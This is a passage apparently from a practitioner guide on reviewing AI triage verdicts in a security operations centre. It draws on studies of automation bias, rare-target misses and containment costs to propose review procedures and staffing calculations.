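The higher threshold accounts for nearly all of the extra misses. By the same formulas, the control group would have missed about 43% of the attacks instead of 17% if its threshold had risen to 0.49 and its sensitivity had stayed at 1.34. If its sensitivity had fallen to 1.18 and its threshold had not changed, it would have missed only about 19%.

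This calculation treats each group as one person and assumes that suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width. With one wrong closure per analyst, the change in sensitivity is uncertain by at least half a unit in either direction. The analysts may have become somewhat worse at recognizing attacks, but the shift in threshold is much harder to explain as chance.

If the threshold is the main problem, giving analysts more training in spotting phishing would probably help less than changing when they see the AI's verdict or what evidence they need before they can agree with it.

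### Why agreeing with the AI made sense

The analysts had good reasons to raise their threshold. They knew that 95% of "not malicious" verdicts were right, and the pay rewarded speed. Someone who copied all 25 verdicts without opening a folder would have scored 35 of the 40 available points. The rates in the results table imply an average of about 33 points for the Aware group and 29 for the control group. Copying would also have been faster than doing the work, so it was probably the best way to earn the $85.

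Real SOCs can create the same incentive without meaning to. If a team counts how many closures each analyst signs off per hour and rarely learns about missed attacks, an analyst who approves every closure will look fast and accurate.

### How far the trial's results apply elsewhere

Microsoft was testing its own product, and Bono uses the results to argue that people should not review "not malicious" verdicts at all. But vendor bias seems unlikely to explain the finding that a wrong verdict nearly tripled the miss rate, because that finding makes AI-assisted review look worse.

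The invented errors are a bigger concern. Every wrong closure in the trial was an attack that the agent had recognized before Bono reversed its verdict. Attacks that an AI misses in live use are probably harder for people to recognize too, so the real catch rate could be lower than 54%. But the borrowed reasons were generic, and an attentive analyst may find more to object to when a real agent misreads a specific piece of evidence.

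The control and Aware groups also saw the emails in different orders. The control group saw attacks scattered through the queue. The Aware group saw the emails marked malicious in positions 1 to 5, followed by 20 emails with only one attack among them. Some of the extra misses may therefore come from the long run of mostly harmless emails rather than the verdict. The Blind group saw the Aware group's order without verdicts, so its error rates could separate the two effects, but Bono does not report them for these emails.

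The whole task took just over 20 minutes, at around 50 seconds per email. That is too short to show how trust changes over months of mostly correct verdicts, or what happens at the end of a night shift. Phishing alerts are also unusually self-contained, with most of the evidence in the email, so the trial can't show how well analysts notice that an agent skipped a search or that a log is missing.

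### Why rare attacks are easier to miss

Missed attacks are 450 times rarer among closures in the running example (1 in 9,000) than among "not malicious" verdicts in the trial (1 in 20).

If the running example's team signed all 2,700 closures a day and its analysts behaved like the Aware group, they would reopen about 378 harmless alerts a day and correct one wrong closure roughly every six days. That is more than 2,000 false leads for every attack found. Few teams would keep this up for long, and the easiest way to reduce the false leads is to raise the threshold again, which would lower the catch rate.

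Researchers have studied this problem in visual search experiments for two decades. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) describes an early study by Wolfe and colleagues in which people looked for a target in a series of images. They missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. Kunar also describes a test in which Evans and colleagues slipped mammograms with known cancers into ordinary clinical work. Trained readers missed 30% of the cancers.

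Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications between searches where targets were rare and searches where about half the images contained one. Rarity had a very large effect on the threshold (a standardized difference of 1.80) and no reliable effect on sensitivity. The pattern was the same in the phishing trial. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners did not differ significantly from novices.

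The true effect may be somewhat smaller, since the larger studies in the analysis found smaller shifts. Most studies used targets that appeared in 2% to 5% of images, and few went below 1%. Finding a shape in a picture is quite different from reading login records, so the exact miss rates probably don't apply to a SOC. But the cause, a growing expectation that nothing is there, applies to almost any repetitive check.

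Feedback can make matters worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in threshold when people learned after every answer whether they had been right. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. A review tool that shows "verdict confirmed" after each signature could have a similar effect. Summaries after a whole block of searches had no reliable effect on the threshold, although that evidence comes from a single publication.

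Several obvious remedies have also failed to remove the effect of rarity. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list studies in which researchers made people wait before answering, showed them which parts of the image they had not yet looked at, or filmed them while they worked. These results are a reason to doubt that a compulsory 30-second delay before the "approve" button would achieve much.

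Adding known targets worked better. In their first experiment, Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. When they mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, the students found more of the targets in the ordinary displays, with no significant rise in false alarms. Later experiments suggested that the extra displays helped by making targets seem more common, and mainly helped students find targets resembling the added ones. If this carries over to security, planting wrongly closed phishing alerts in the queue would do little to help reviewers catch a stolen login.

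### Do explanations and confidence scores help?

An explanation gives the reviewer something to check, but it can also make a wrong verdict more convincing. Bono prints one explanation for an email marked "not malicious". It cites the sender's domain and branding, the unsubscribe options and the lack of any sign of phishing. It also mentions that the sender was new to the recipient and that the domain's reputation was unknown. An attacker can copy the branding and add an unsubscribe link. The explanation is still useful if the analyst tests its claims, but much less so if they only ask whether it sounds reasonable.

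*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites some studies in which explanations reduced overreliance on AI and others in which they increased it. It also cites a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that explanations made no significant difference to the performance of people working with AI.

Some designs have produced more encouraging results. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores helped people match their trust to the model's reliability. It also cites work by Li and colleagues on diabetes prediction, where explanations combined with guided reflection reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. The reflection may account for much of the second result, since explanations alone have a mixed record.

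Showing reviewers a "harmless" verdict can make them miss real problems. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, asked 152 people without medical training to look for cancers in mammograms. Some saw a message only when the AI suspected a cancer. Others saw a message on every image, such as "Cancer Absent" when the AI suspected none. People missed more cancers when every image carried a message, and the number of false alarms did not change. A review screen that labels each closed alert "benign" may therefore be worse than one that shows no label until the analyst has looked at the evidence.

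How a team describes the AI's accuracy also matters. In an experiment with 175 students, Vicente and Matute told one group that the AI was "80% correct" and another that it was "20% wrong". The students who read about its errors followed fewer of its wrong suggestions. But in a later experiment, people who had both this warning and the AI's advice still made more errors than people who worked alone.

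Telling reviewers how accurate the AI is may not help at all in other settings. In *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, Kunar, Montana and Watson (2024) tested 645 people on mammograms. Telling participants how often the AI correctly marked a cancer did not change how many cancers they missed. It increased their false alarms when that rate was 33% or 67%, but not when it was 83%.

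For closed alerts, how a team describes the AI's accuracy could make a large difference to how safe the AI seems. In the running example, the team could truthfully tell reviewers either that 99.99% of the AI's closures are right or that the AI closes 1 in 20 attack alerts. The second statement seems more likely to keep reviewers vigilant, although no study covered here has compared the two.

A confidence score has a further problem, which is that the right cutoff depends on the cost of a mistake. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, use a standard formula. If *C*ₘ is the cost of missing an attack and *C*ₑ is the cost of an unnecessary escalation, the analyst should escalate when the probability of an attack is at least:

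*C*ₑ / (*C*ₑ + *C*ₘ)

If a missed attack costs ten times as much as an unnecessary escalation, the cutoff is 1/11, or about 9%. An alert that is "88% likely to be harmless" is therefore not safe to close, because its 12% chance of being an attack is above the cutoff. The formula works only if the scores are well calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 12% of alerts with this score come from attacks.

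Chowdhury and Tanvir also report that badly presented confidence scores increase missed attacks, but their result comes from a simulation without human analysts. They assumed that people shown such scores would escalate an alert only if its score was above 70%, and a stricter cutoff naturally leads to more misses. They propose a study with real analysts, which would be much more informative.

The AI can also withhold a verdict when it is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study with clinicians, found less harm from automation bias overall but more false negatives. A team that lets its agent return "uncertain" should check that analysts don't treat the missing verdict as a sign that nothing is wrong.

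Much of this research uses students or online volunteers, who may care less about the answer than someone doing their job. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. All four studies without it tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Three other studies also did this, and their evidence of automation bias was much weaker. Professional expertise seems to offer some protection, but it was clearly not enough in the Microsoft trial, where professionals doing a realistic task still missed nearly half of the wrongly cleared attacks.

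### Looking at the evidence before the verdict

If a verdict raises the reviewer's threshold, one remedy is to hide the verdict until the reviewer has formed a view. Several studies outside security have tested this.

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), people judged defendants from witness testimony. Some saw the AI's assessment before judging and others saw it afterward. Wrong advice reduced accuracy more when people saw it before judging. The participants were laypeople, and in the first experiment each saw only three cases, and the AI was wrong on the last one.

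Pathologists who gave their own estimate first mostly kept to it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), they judged whether the share of tumor cells in a sample was above 25%, and then saw the AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they abandoned a correct judgment after wrong advice 38 times and corrected a mistaken one after right advice 29 times. Time pressure did not make wrong reversals more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The 38 cases are about 7% of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so this figure cannot be compared with the 46% in the phishing trial.

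Kunar's experiment is the most useful here because its targets were rare and it separated different kinds of AI error. Twenty students looked for cancers that appeared in 10% of mammograms. In one condition, the AI's marks appeared with the image. In the other, the students answered before seeing the marks, then answered again. Answering first cut misses from 29% to 21% without increasing false alarms.

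However, nearly all of this gain came from images where the AI had marked the wrong place. When the AI left a real cancer unmarked, which is the closest match to wrongly closing an alert, answering first made no significant difference. A student who had overlooked the cancer had no new reason to look again when the AI also marked nothing. The experiment was small, and the students made their first decision in just over a second, so it doesn't rule out a benefit for analysts who spend several minutes on an alert.

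However, when the AI had correctly marked the cancer, answering first raised the miss rate from 6% to 11%, perhaps because the students were reluctant to abandon their first answer. In a SOC, this would mainly affect alerts that the AI had correctly escalated. For closed alerts, the equivalent risk is that a reviewer sticks with a mistaken suspicion, which wastes time but doesn't let an attacker through.

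Hiding the verdict is therefore worth trying, but it may not help much unless the reviewer also has a better way to find what the AI overlooked.

### A procedure for closed alerts

The following procedure combines an independent first view with a check for missing evidence. No study covered here has tested the whole procedure on security analysts, and the evidence for its steps varies widely. The Lyon and Warsaw login alert, which the AI closed because the Warsaw address appeared to belong to the company's VPN, serves as the example.

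1. **Form a view before reading the verdict.** The reviewer opens the original login records, without the AI's summary, and writes down whether the alert looks harmless or suspicious. A short note is enough, such as "probably VPN, but check for a new login method". Writing it down matters because the studies above asked people to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's.

Researchers have tested this step in medicine and simulated court cases, with the mixed results described above. It is harder to apply in a SOC, because an analyst who opens a queue called "closed by AI" already knows the verdict. A team can hide the verdict by mixing closed and escalated alerts. In the running example, if a queue had 100 of each, about 1 alert in 105 would be an attack, instead of 1 in 9,000. Mixing might also reduce the effect of rarity, but if Becker and colleagues' results carry over, it would help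 mostly with attacks similar to those the AI already escalates.

2. **List the evidence that should exist.** If the employee was using the VPN, the Warsaw address should appear in the company's list of VPN addresses, and the browser should match the one used in Lyon. If an attacker stole the session, there may be an unfamiliar browser, an unusual application or a newly registered login method. The reviewer makes this list before opening the AI's activity log, then compares the two. If the AI never searched the audit logs for a new login method, the gap is now easy to see.

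None of the studies tested this step on people. The closest support is Li and colleagues' work on guided reflection, which involved a different task. A team should prepare the list in advance for its most common alert types. Elastic's investigation guide for this rule would be a good starting point.

3. **Check which searches came back empty, and whether the logs were arriving.** AI agents often treat an empty search as a sign of safety, and a reviewer can make the same mistake. Suppose the search for new login methods returned nothing. The reviewer should run the search again without the employee's name, to see whether the audit log contains any events at all from that morning. If it contains none, the log was probably missing or late, and the empty search says nothing about the employee. If other people's events are there, the reviewer should check that the AI used the right account name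 and time window. Only then does the empty result count as evidence.

The reason for this step is the errors that Tsegai and colleagues found in AI agents. The step has not been tested on human reviewers, but it usually takes one or two extra searches and addresses a known cause of wrong closures.

4. **Decide, then compare with the AI.** The reviewer can apply the standard that Tsegai and colleagues set for AIDA's Judge, and close the alert only if there is positive evidence of a harmless explanation or the alert's own contents show no sign of attack tools, reconnaissance or unusual behavior. Two logins 1,400 km apart within 40 minutes are unusual in themselves, so this alert needs a positive explanation. A match with the company's VPN list would help provide one, provided that the browser also matches and nothing suggests that someone else was using the account.

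The reviewer then opens the AI's verdict and reasons, a step that should be mandatory. When Kunar let students choose whether to see the AI's marks, they looked at them in only 34% of cases and missed more cancers than when the marks appeared automatically. If the reviewer and the AI disagree, the reviewer should identify the fact that would settle the disagreement and check it in the original records. If the records can't settle it, the alert should stay open.

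Researchers have tested this standard for closing alerts only as part of an AI system and did not measure its effect separately.

A team could test the procedure by randomly assigning reviewers to see the verdict either first or last, then giving both groups the same wrongly closed alerts from simulated attacks. It should count both the attacks reviewers miss and the harmless alerts they reopen, since a group could miss fewer attacks just by becoming more suspicious of every alert. If the procedure cut misses from 46% to 30%, the team would need about 140 independent reviews of wrongly closed alerts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

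## Reviewing an alert the AI has escalated

Attacks are about 170 times more common among the alerts the AI escalates than among those it closes. In the running example they still make up only 1 in 53 escalated alerts, so the analyst rejects most of the AI's verdicts. But confirming one may lead to containment, which can stop people from working.

When an analyst wrongly approves a containment, people usually notice quickly because someone can't log in or a server stops responding. A wrongly rejected escalation stays as hidden as an attack alert the AI wrongly closes. In the phishing trial, analysts dismissed 12% of the attacks that the AI had correctly labeled malicious. At that rate, the team in the running example would reject about 0.7 of the 5.7 attack alerts escalated each day, more than twice as many as the AI wrongly closes.

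### Confirming or rejecting the verdict

Suppose that at 2:10 a.m. the AI escalates an alert about a file server that has been sending data for ten minutes to a storage address it has never used before. The AI classifies the transfer as data theft, with high confidence, and recommends isolating the server and disabling the account that started the transfer. The transfer is actually the nightly backup. The backup team changed storage providers the day before and didn't tell the security team.

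The analyst needs evidence that would differ depending on whether the transfer was a backup or data theft. A large transfer at night to a new address fits both explanations. So does an address belonging to a well-known cloud provider, since attackers can rent storage there too. The backup software's job log is more useful because it shows whether a scheduled job started the transfer and whether a similar one ran on earlier nights.

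Even that isn't enough, because an attacker who controls the backup software could change where the job sends its data. The analyst has to establish who owns the storage account by checking a purchase or change record, or by phoning the backup administrator on a known number. A chat message from the account under suspicion would prove very little.

If the company owns the storage account and the job is the usual one, the analyst can reject the verdict. If nobody answers the phone at 2:10 a.m., the alert stays open and the analyst has to decide whether to start containment without knowing which explanation is right.

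### Checking the AI's account against the records

The AI can be right that an attack happened and still get important details wrong. Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, studied this with 18 Google security analysts and 50 real incidents from 2022 and 2023, ten each of cloud intrusion, cryptocurrency mining, exposed credentials, malware and phishing. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024, wrote a short summary of each incident from the investigation notes. Fifteen of the analysts compared its summaries with those their colleagues had written at the time, without being told which was which.

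The analysts preferred the human summary in 128 of 211 comparisons (61%). They pointed to factual errors in the AI's summary in 42% of comparisons and in the human summary in 4%. They also said the AI's summary was missing details in 35% of comparisons. But in 41% they credited the AI's summary with useful details, many of which the human summary lacked.

Some of the errors could change a containment decision. One summary implied that malware had been blocked before it ran, when its first stage had already run. Another reported that a support engineer had told a user to change their credentials, when an analyst had only recommended that the engineer do so. The model made these mistakes even though it had been given the investigators' notes. Newer models probably make fewer, but a triage agent also has to find the evidence itself, and it can make mistakes there too.

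In a second experiment, analysts either edited an AI draft or wrote a summary from scratch. Of the 75 AI drafts, 59% needed at least one factual correction. Editing took 250 seconds on average and writing from scratch took 310, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.208). These times include reading up on an unfamiliar incident, which may have hidden some of the time saved. Google (2024) had reported that AI drafting cut the time per summary by 51%.

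Two other analysts preferred the edited drafts to the original human summaries in 77% of 150 comparisons and the originals in 11%. Some of this advantage may be because analysts wrote the originals during real work but edited the drafts for a study that spelled out what a good summary contains.

One participant valued writing summaries because it made them check one last time that they had followed every lead and that the story made sense. An analyst who signs the AI's text loses that check. Analysts would keep some of it if they wrote the conclusion themselves and took only supporting details from the AI.

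In the backup case, suppose the AI reports that the server "sent 400 GB to an unknown party". The network record shows that only 75 GB has been sent so far, and 400 GB is the full size of the job. If this were theft, most of the data would not yet have left the server, and containment could still protect it.

### Checking without redoing the investigation

An analyst who has found a few such errors may start to recheck every finding, and then the AI saves no time. This happened to some of the Google analysts, who rated 17% of the drafts harder to edit than to write from scratch. One said that when the AI made things up, fact-checking took longer than writing the summary without it.

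The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) suggests that large savings are possible. The alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, randomly assigned 148 people with SOC or incident response experience to investigate two simulated alerts with or without Dropzone AI's product. One alert was for unauthorized access to an Amazon S3 storage bucket, and the other was for failed Microsoft Entra logins that suggested someone was trying stolen passwords. The group without the product used the conventional security tools AWS GuardDuty and Microsoft Sentinel.

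An answer counted as accurate if the participant correctly judged whether the alert needed further action. Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) gives these results:

| Scenario | Speed with AI | Accuracy with AI | Accuracy without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 storage bucket | 45% faster | 97% | 68% |
| Entra failed logins | 61% faster | 85% | 63% |

Thoroughness also declined less in the AI group. Researchers scored each investigation on seven expected steps, and the score fell from the first scenario to the second by 16% with AI and by 29% without it.

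Accounts of the study give different accuracy figures. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives 86% and 81% for the group without AI, which would reduce the gains to 11 and 4 percentage points. The figures in the table are more likely to be right, because they match the 22–29% improvement the alliance advertises, if that range is in percentage points.

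Dropzone AI has an interest in the result. In its announcement, it calls the study "independent" and also describes the research as a partnership. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) discloses that Dropzone is a corporate member that supports the project and states that the company had no influence over the content.

A more basic problem is that the headline results don't show what analysts do when the AI is wrong. The study concerned escalations where people had to validate a malicious finding. If both alerts did need further action, as that description suggests, someone who agreed with every escalation would have scored 100%. Confidence was also a poor guide to whether an answer was right. Both groups rated their confidence at 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4, even though the group without AI made far more mistakes. The ratings are therefore weak evidence for Virtualization Review's interpretation that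 the AI didn't create false assurance.

A reasonable compromise is to check only the facts that could change the decision. For the backup, these are who owns the storage account, what started the transfer and how much data has left. If the AI got any of these wrong, the analyst has good reason to reopen the whole investigation. The analyst can correct other errors later, such as a wrong operating system listed for the server.

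The analyst can also record an exception so that the same false alarm doesn't return every night. The exception should cover only this backup job, server and storage account. A broader exception, such as "large transfers from the file server at night", would also cover an attacker who copied data during those hours.

### Judging the scope

If the transfer had been theft, isolating the file server might have left the attacker on the laptop where the intrusion began. The analyst would need to find out where the account had logged in, whether other servers had contacted the same storage address, and when the first transfer happened, which may have been before the period the AI searched.

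Summaries can also easily overstate an attack. In the Google study, one AI summary implied that a compromised machine was running a machine learning model, which made the machine seem more critical than it was. A human-written summary described a whole computing cluster as compromised when the attacker had reached only one virtual machine.

Automatic containment can also confuse analysts. According to CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026), analysts at one organization saw restrictions appear across several devices and thought an attack was spreading. They called in security leadership before discovering that Defender had imposed the restrictions. An analyst should therefore check whether the company's own tools caused a locked account or an unreachable device before counting it as further evidence of an attack.

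### Approving or refusing containment

According to *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026), an AI that proposes containment should weigh data security against availability and business continuity, cite concrete records, and predict what will happen if nobody acts. An analyst can use the same criteria to decide whether to approve the proposal.

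The choice is usually between acting now and acting after a further check. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real, *D* the cost of disrupting the business if it isn't, and *L* the extra damage that a real attacker would do during the check. Acting now has the lower expected cost when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*D*, which means when *p* is above:

*D* / (*D* + *L*)

This has the same form as the cutoff for escalating an alert, but *L* is much smaller than the cost of a whole breach, because it covers only the time the check takes. Suppose the check takes 15 minutes and a thief would do $50,000 of extra damage in that time. With assumed costs for three possible actions, the cutoffs are:

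| Action | Assumed cost if the transfer is harmless | Act now if the chance of an attack is above |
|---|---|---|
| Block the one storage address | $200 | 0.4% |
| Isolate the server at 2:10 a.m. | $2,000 | 4% |
| Isolate the server at 10 a.m. | $40,000 | 44% |

Before the analyst checks anything, an average escalated alert in the running example has about a 2% chance of coming from an attack. That is high enough to justify blocking the address at once, but too low to justify isolating the server, even at night. The calculation assumes that each action would stop all the extra damage. If the thief could switch to another address, so that the block prevented only half of that damage, the cutoff for blocking would rise to 0.8%, still below 2%.

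### When delay looks dangerous

Delay can be harmful. At one gigabit per second, about 110 GB leaves the server in 15 minutes, and all 400 GB would be gone in under an hour. Reports of fast attackers also add pressure to approve quickly. TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds* cites a finding by Mandiant, Google's incident response business, that the median time before an intruder handed access to a second criminal group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

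That figure measures a handover between criminals, not the time they need to steal data. If an attack does unfold in seconds, even a hurried approval won't stop it. The need for speed is therefore a better reason to let software take limited, reversible actions by itself than to ask analysts to approve severe ones with less checking.

Microsoft describes a case at QNET, a direct-selling company, in which Defender isolated an employee's device 128 seconds after the first alert, without an analyst acting. Microsoft saw no further malicious activity on the device. The isolation was set to end automatically so that a mistake wouldn't disrupt work for long. Microsoft chose this success as an example, so it doesn't show how often such isolations are wrong. Microsoft puts the precision of its automatic containment at 99% or higher, which would mean that up to 1 in 100 of these actions hits something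 harmless.

An analyst who is still unsure can block the storage address while trying to reach the backup administrator. The block should have an expiry time, and someone should be responsible for reviewing it before then. Otherwise a harmless backup may fail for days, or a real attacker may regain access when the block ends.

### Which actions can be undone

*SENTINEL-RL* (2026) sorts actions into three tiers. The AI gathers evidence without approval. Reversible containment, such as quarantining a mailbox, runs automatically only after a second AI component has checked the reasoning. An analyst must click an approval button for actions in the top tier.

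The label "reversible" can be misleading. Microsoft lets security teams undo most automatic remediation after a false positive, but not actions taken through Live Response, its tool for working directly on a device. Restoring a setting also doesn't recover what people lost in the meantime. The analyst can reconnect the file server in minutes, but if isolating it interrupted the backup and a disk fails the next morning, the company may have no copy of the previous day's work.

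People often assume that locking an account by mistake does little harm. VentureBeat comes close to this view when it recommends automating password resets early because they have a "low blast radius". Valente and Zalewski (2026), in *Beyond Zero*, go further and expect software to make the vast majority of containment decisions at Google. In their design, the system can ease a restriction when the user passes a check, such as touching a security key, but the security team may have to interview the user before lifting some restrictions.

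Wrongly locking one ordinary employee's account probably does little harm. In April 2025, a new Microsoft service wrongly flagged accounts as having leaked passwords. Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) describes one resulting lockout on a Saturday morning, which forced the account's owner to log in again. But Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* reports that the same fault hit many organizations at once. The disruption grows quickly when hundreds of people can't work and all call the same help desk.

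The argument is weakest for accounts that other systems or people depend on. The account in the backup case might also run the payroll export, so disabling it could stop both jobs. Locking administrators' accounts can shut out the people who would undo the mistake. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026) shows that an attacker could cause such lockouts deliberately by imitating an attack well enough to trigger automatic containment. In Enriquez's test network, Defender disabled every account, including the domain administrator's.

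Defender lets customers exempt particular accounts from automatic containment, but Microsoft advises against it because exempt accounts get less protection. A sensible compromise is to exempt one or two closely monitored emergency administrator accounts, require approval before disabling accounts that run shared services, and limit how many ordinary accounts the AI can lock in an hour without a person's approval.

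## Working out how many reviews a shift can carry

A review policy is realistic only if the team has the hours to carry it out. Whether it does depends on how many alerts people will review, how long each review takes, and how much of a shift is left for reviewing.

### What goes into one review

Reading the AI's account is usually the quickest part of a review. In the university SOC that Banstola and colleagues studied, researchers working as analysts found that they spent much of a manual shift copying data between systems and waiting for results, and a small fraction of it judging whether alerts were real intrusions. An AI agent removes much of this copying, but analysts still have to do some of it whenever they go back to the original records.

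Correcting the AI takes little time on most alerts but a lot on a few. When analysts in that SOC rejected a draft, they usually rewrote the report from scratch instead of fixing it. They restarted the AI's investigation on 14 of the 108 tickets, and on 12 they filled in details about the device, user or traffic that its tools had missed.

Handovers also take time. *Ask Me Anything* (2017) describes an analyst's working day, in which each shift begins with a briefing on current investigations, open alerts, their ticket numbers and who is working on each. An analyst who inherits a half-finished review has to repeat some of it before signing.

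The running example assumes 10 minutes for each alert the AI escalates, made up as follows:

| Part of the review | Assumed average minutes |
|---|---|
| Reading the AI's account | 1 |
| Opening and checking the original records | 4 |
| Switching between tools, copying and waiting | 1.5 |
| Writing the reason for the decision | 1.5 |
| Handing over unfinished alerts | 0.5 |
| Redoing the AI's work (15 minutes on 1 alert in 10) | 1.5 |
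| Total | 10 |

### The staffing formula

The number of shifts a team needs each day is:

shifts = (reviews × minutes per review) / (60 × usable hours per shift)

If different kinds of review take different amounts of time, the team first adds up the minutes for each kind. Usable hours are the hours left after the shift briefing, breaks, meetings and training.

Suppose the team in the running example has ten analyst shifts a day with six usable hours each, or 60 hours in total. Reviewing 300 escalated alerts at 10 minutes each takes 50 hours. That leaves 10 hours for the 2,700 closures, or about 13 seconds each. The result is very sensitive to the time spent on escalations:

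| Minutes per escalated alert | Hours left for closures | Seconds per closure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35 | 47 |
| 8 | 20 | 27 |
| 10 | 10 | 13 |
| 11 | 5 | 7 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 |

Spending one extra minute on each escalation halves the time left for checking closures, and spending two leaves none. Checking every closure for five minutes would take 225 hours, or more than 37 shifts, on top of the work on escalations.

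Thirteen seconds isn't enough to read the AI's reasons. Bono prints an explanation for a "not malicious" email that is 106 words long, which takes about 27 seconds to read at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute. An analyst with 47 seconds could finish it and have 20 seconds left for the evidence. Time pressure may also make people more likely to accept the AI's answer.

Six usable hours in an eight-hour shift may be optimistic. *Two Can Play That Game* (Shah, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) modeled a SOC at the US Army Research Laboratory and assumed that analysts spend 80% of a shift on alerts, but *Ask Me Anything* puts alert triage at 50% of an analyst's time. At 50%, ten shifts provide 40 hours, which is not enough for the 300 escalations even if nobody reviews any closures.

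### How long reviews take in practice

Good data on review times are scarce. Casoria, Araldo and colleagues (2026) note in *From Hype to ROI* that analyst effort has no standard measure and that industry figures mostly record elapsed time. An alert that waits three hours for a five-minute review is recorded as taking three hours and five minutes, a figure that helps in judging delay but can't be used to plan staffing.

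The best logged figure for a quick review is 50.5 seconds per email, the average for analysts in the phishing trial who saw the AI's verdict. At that pace, 2,700 closures would take 38 hours, leaving about 4.4 minutes for each escalation. The analysts still missed 46% of the attacks that the AI had wrongly cleared, so 50 seconds is not a generous allowance.

Fuller investigations take 10 minutes or more. At the university SOC, the median time from loading a ticket into the AI to closing it was 11.5 minutes, and the middle half of tickets took between 7.3 and 27.9 minutes. The three regular users had medians of 7.6, 9.9 and 20.6 minutes. These times include time spent on other alerts and shift changes, so they overstate the work each ticket took. *SherAgent* (2026) reports a user study in which analysts needed 10 to 20 minutes to triage and investigate one high-severity alert.

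In the Army model, an analyst works much faster, inspecting 60 alerts in 15 minutes, or one every 15 seconds. That is close to the running example's 13 seconds, but in this first inspection the analyst only decides how severe the alert is and whether it needs a second, detailed inspection.

*Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) compared live operations at organizations that adopted Microsoft's Copilot assistant with those of a control group. In the third month, adopters resolved incidents 30% faster on average. This result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049), and there was no significant difference in the first two months. The 30% figure also refers to elapsed time, which can fall because incidents wait less, even if analysts work just as long on each.

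Estimates and surveys vary much more. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) reports SOC operators' estimates that tier 1 analysts spend about 10 minutes on an alert and tier 2 analysts up to two hours. Casoria and colleagues assume 10, 30 or 60 minutes depending on severity. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) cites a Prophet Security survey with an average of 75 minutes per investigation. At that rate, the running example's escalations alone would take 375 hours a day. The survey's respondents may have been thinking of full investigations, or included waiting time.

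Claims about time saved often rest on such estimates. Kohgadai reports that AI users in the Prophet survey put the average reduction at about a third, and applies that to the 75-minute figure to get 25 minutes saved per alert. The university analysts' savings of 30–50% also depend on their memory of how long manual work took. One of them had estimated 8 minutes for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one. With the AI, that analyst took a median of 20.6 minutes per ticket but still reported saving 10 minutes on each.

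A team is better off timing its own reviews. *Testing SOAR Tools in Use* (2022), a study of SOC automation software, used a background script to time each investigation and count how often the analyst switched windows. A SOC could time its reviews for a few weeks, separately for each common alert type, pausing the clock when the analyst turns to something else. It should use the mean in the staffing formula rather than the median, because a few two-hour investigations add hours of work but barely change the median.

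### Why a full schedule creates long delays

The running example's plan would fail in practice because it fills all 60 usable hours and alerts don't arrive at even intervals. Analysts sometimes run out of work and sometimes fall behind, and they can't use idle time to review alerts that haven't arrived yet. A fuller schedule leaves them less time to catch up.

Queueing theory gives the size of the effect. Suppose one analyst handles alerts that arrive at random, and every review takes *m* minutes. If the work fills a share *ρ* of the analyst's time, the average wait before a review starts is:

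*mρ* / (2(1 − *ρ*))

For 10-minute reviews, this gives:

| Share of time in use | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 minutes |
| 80% | 20 minutes |
| 90% | 45 minutes |
| 95% | 1 hour 35 minutes |
| 99% | 8 hours 15 minutes |

Waits are shorter when several analysts share a queue, but they still climb steeply as the workload nears 100% of capacity. Uneven review times also lengthen waits. If the standard deviation of review times equals the mean, the average wait is twice as long as it would be if every review took the same time.

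The SOC that Shah and colleagues modeled runs close to this limit. It normally receives 1,919 alerts an hour and can inspect 1,920. Their model treats the whole team as one very fast analyst, and on that assumption the formula gives an average wait of half an hour. If arrivals fell by 5%, to 1,824 an hour, the wait would drop to 18 seconds. At 1,920 the queue would have no stable length, because the team would have no spare capacity to clear a backlog. The laboratory considers an average wait of more than four hours unacceptable.

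A team therefore has to leave some time unscheduled. If the team in the running example schedules 85% of its 60 hours, it has 51 hours for reviews. Spending 50 of those on escalations leaves one hour for closures, or about 1.3 seconds per closure. If each escalation takes five minutes, 26 hours are left, or 35 seconds per closure.

The team could instead review escalations first and fit closures into the quiet periods. This protects the urgent work but pushes most of the delay onto the closures, so an attack that the AI wrongly closed would wait longest for human review.

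### Bursts and night shifts

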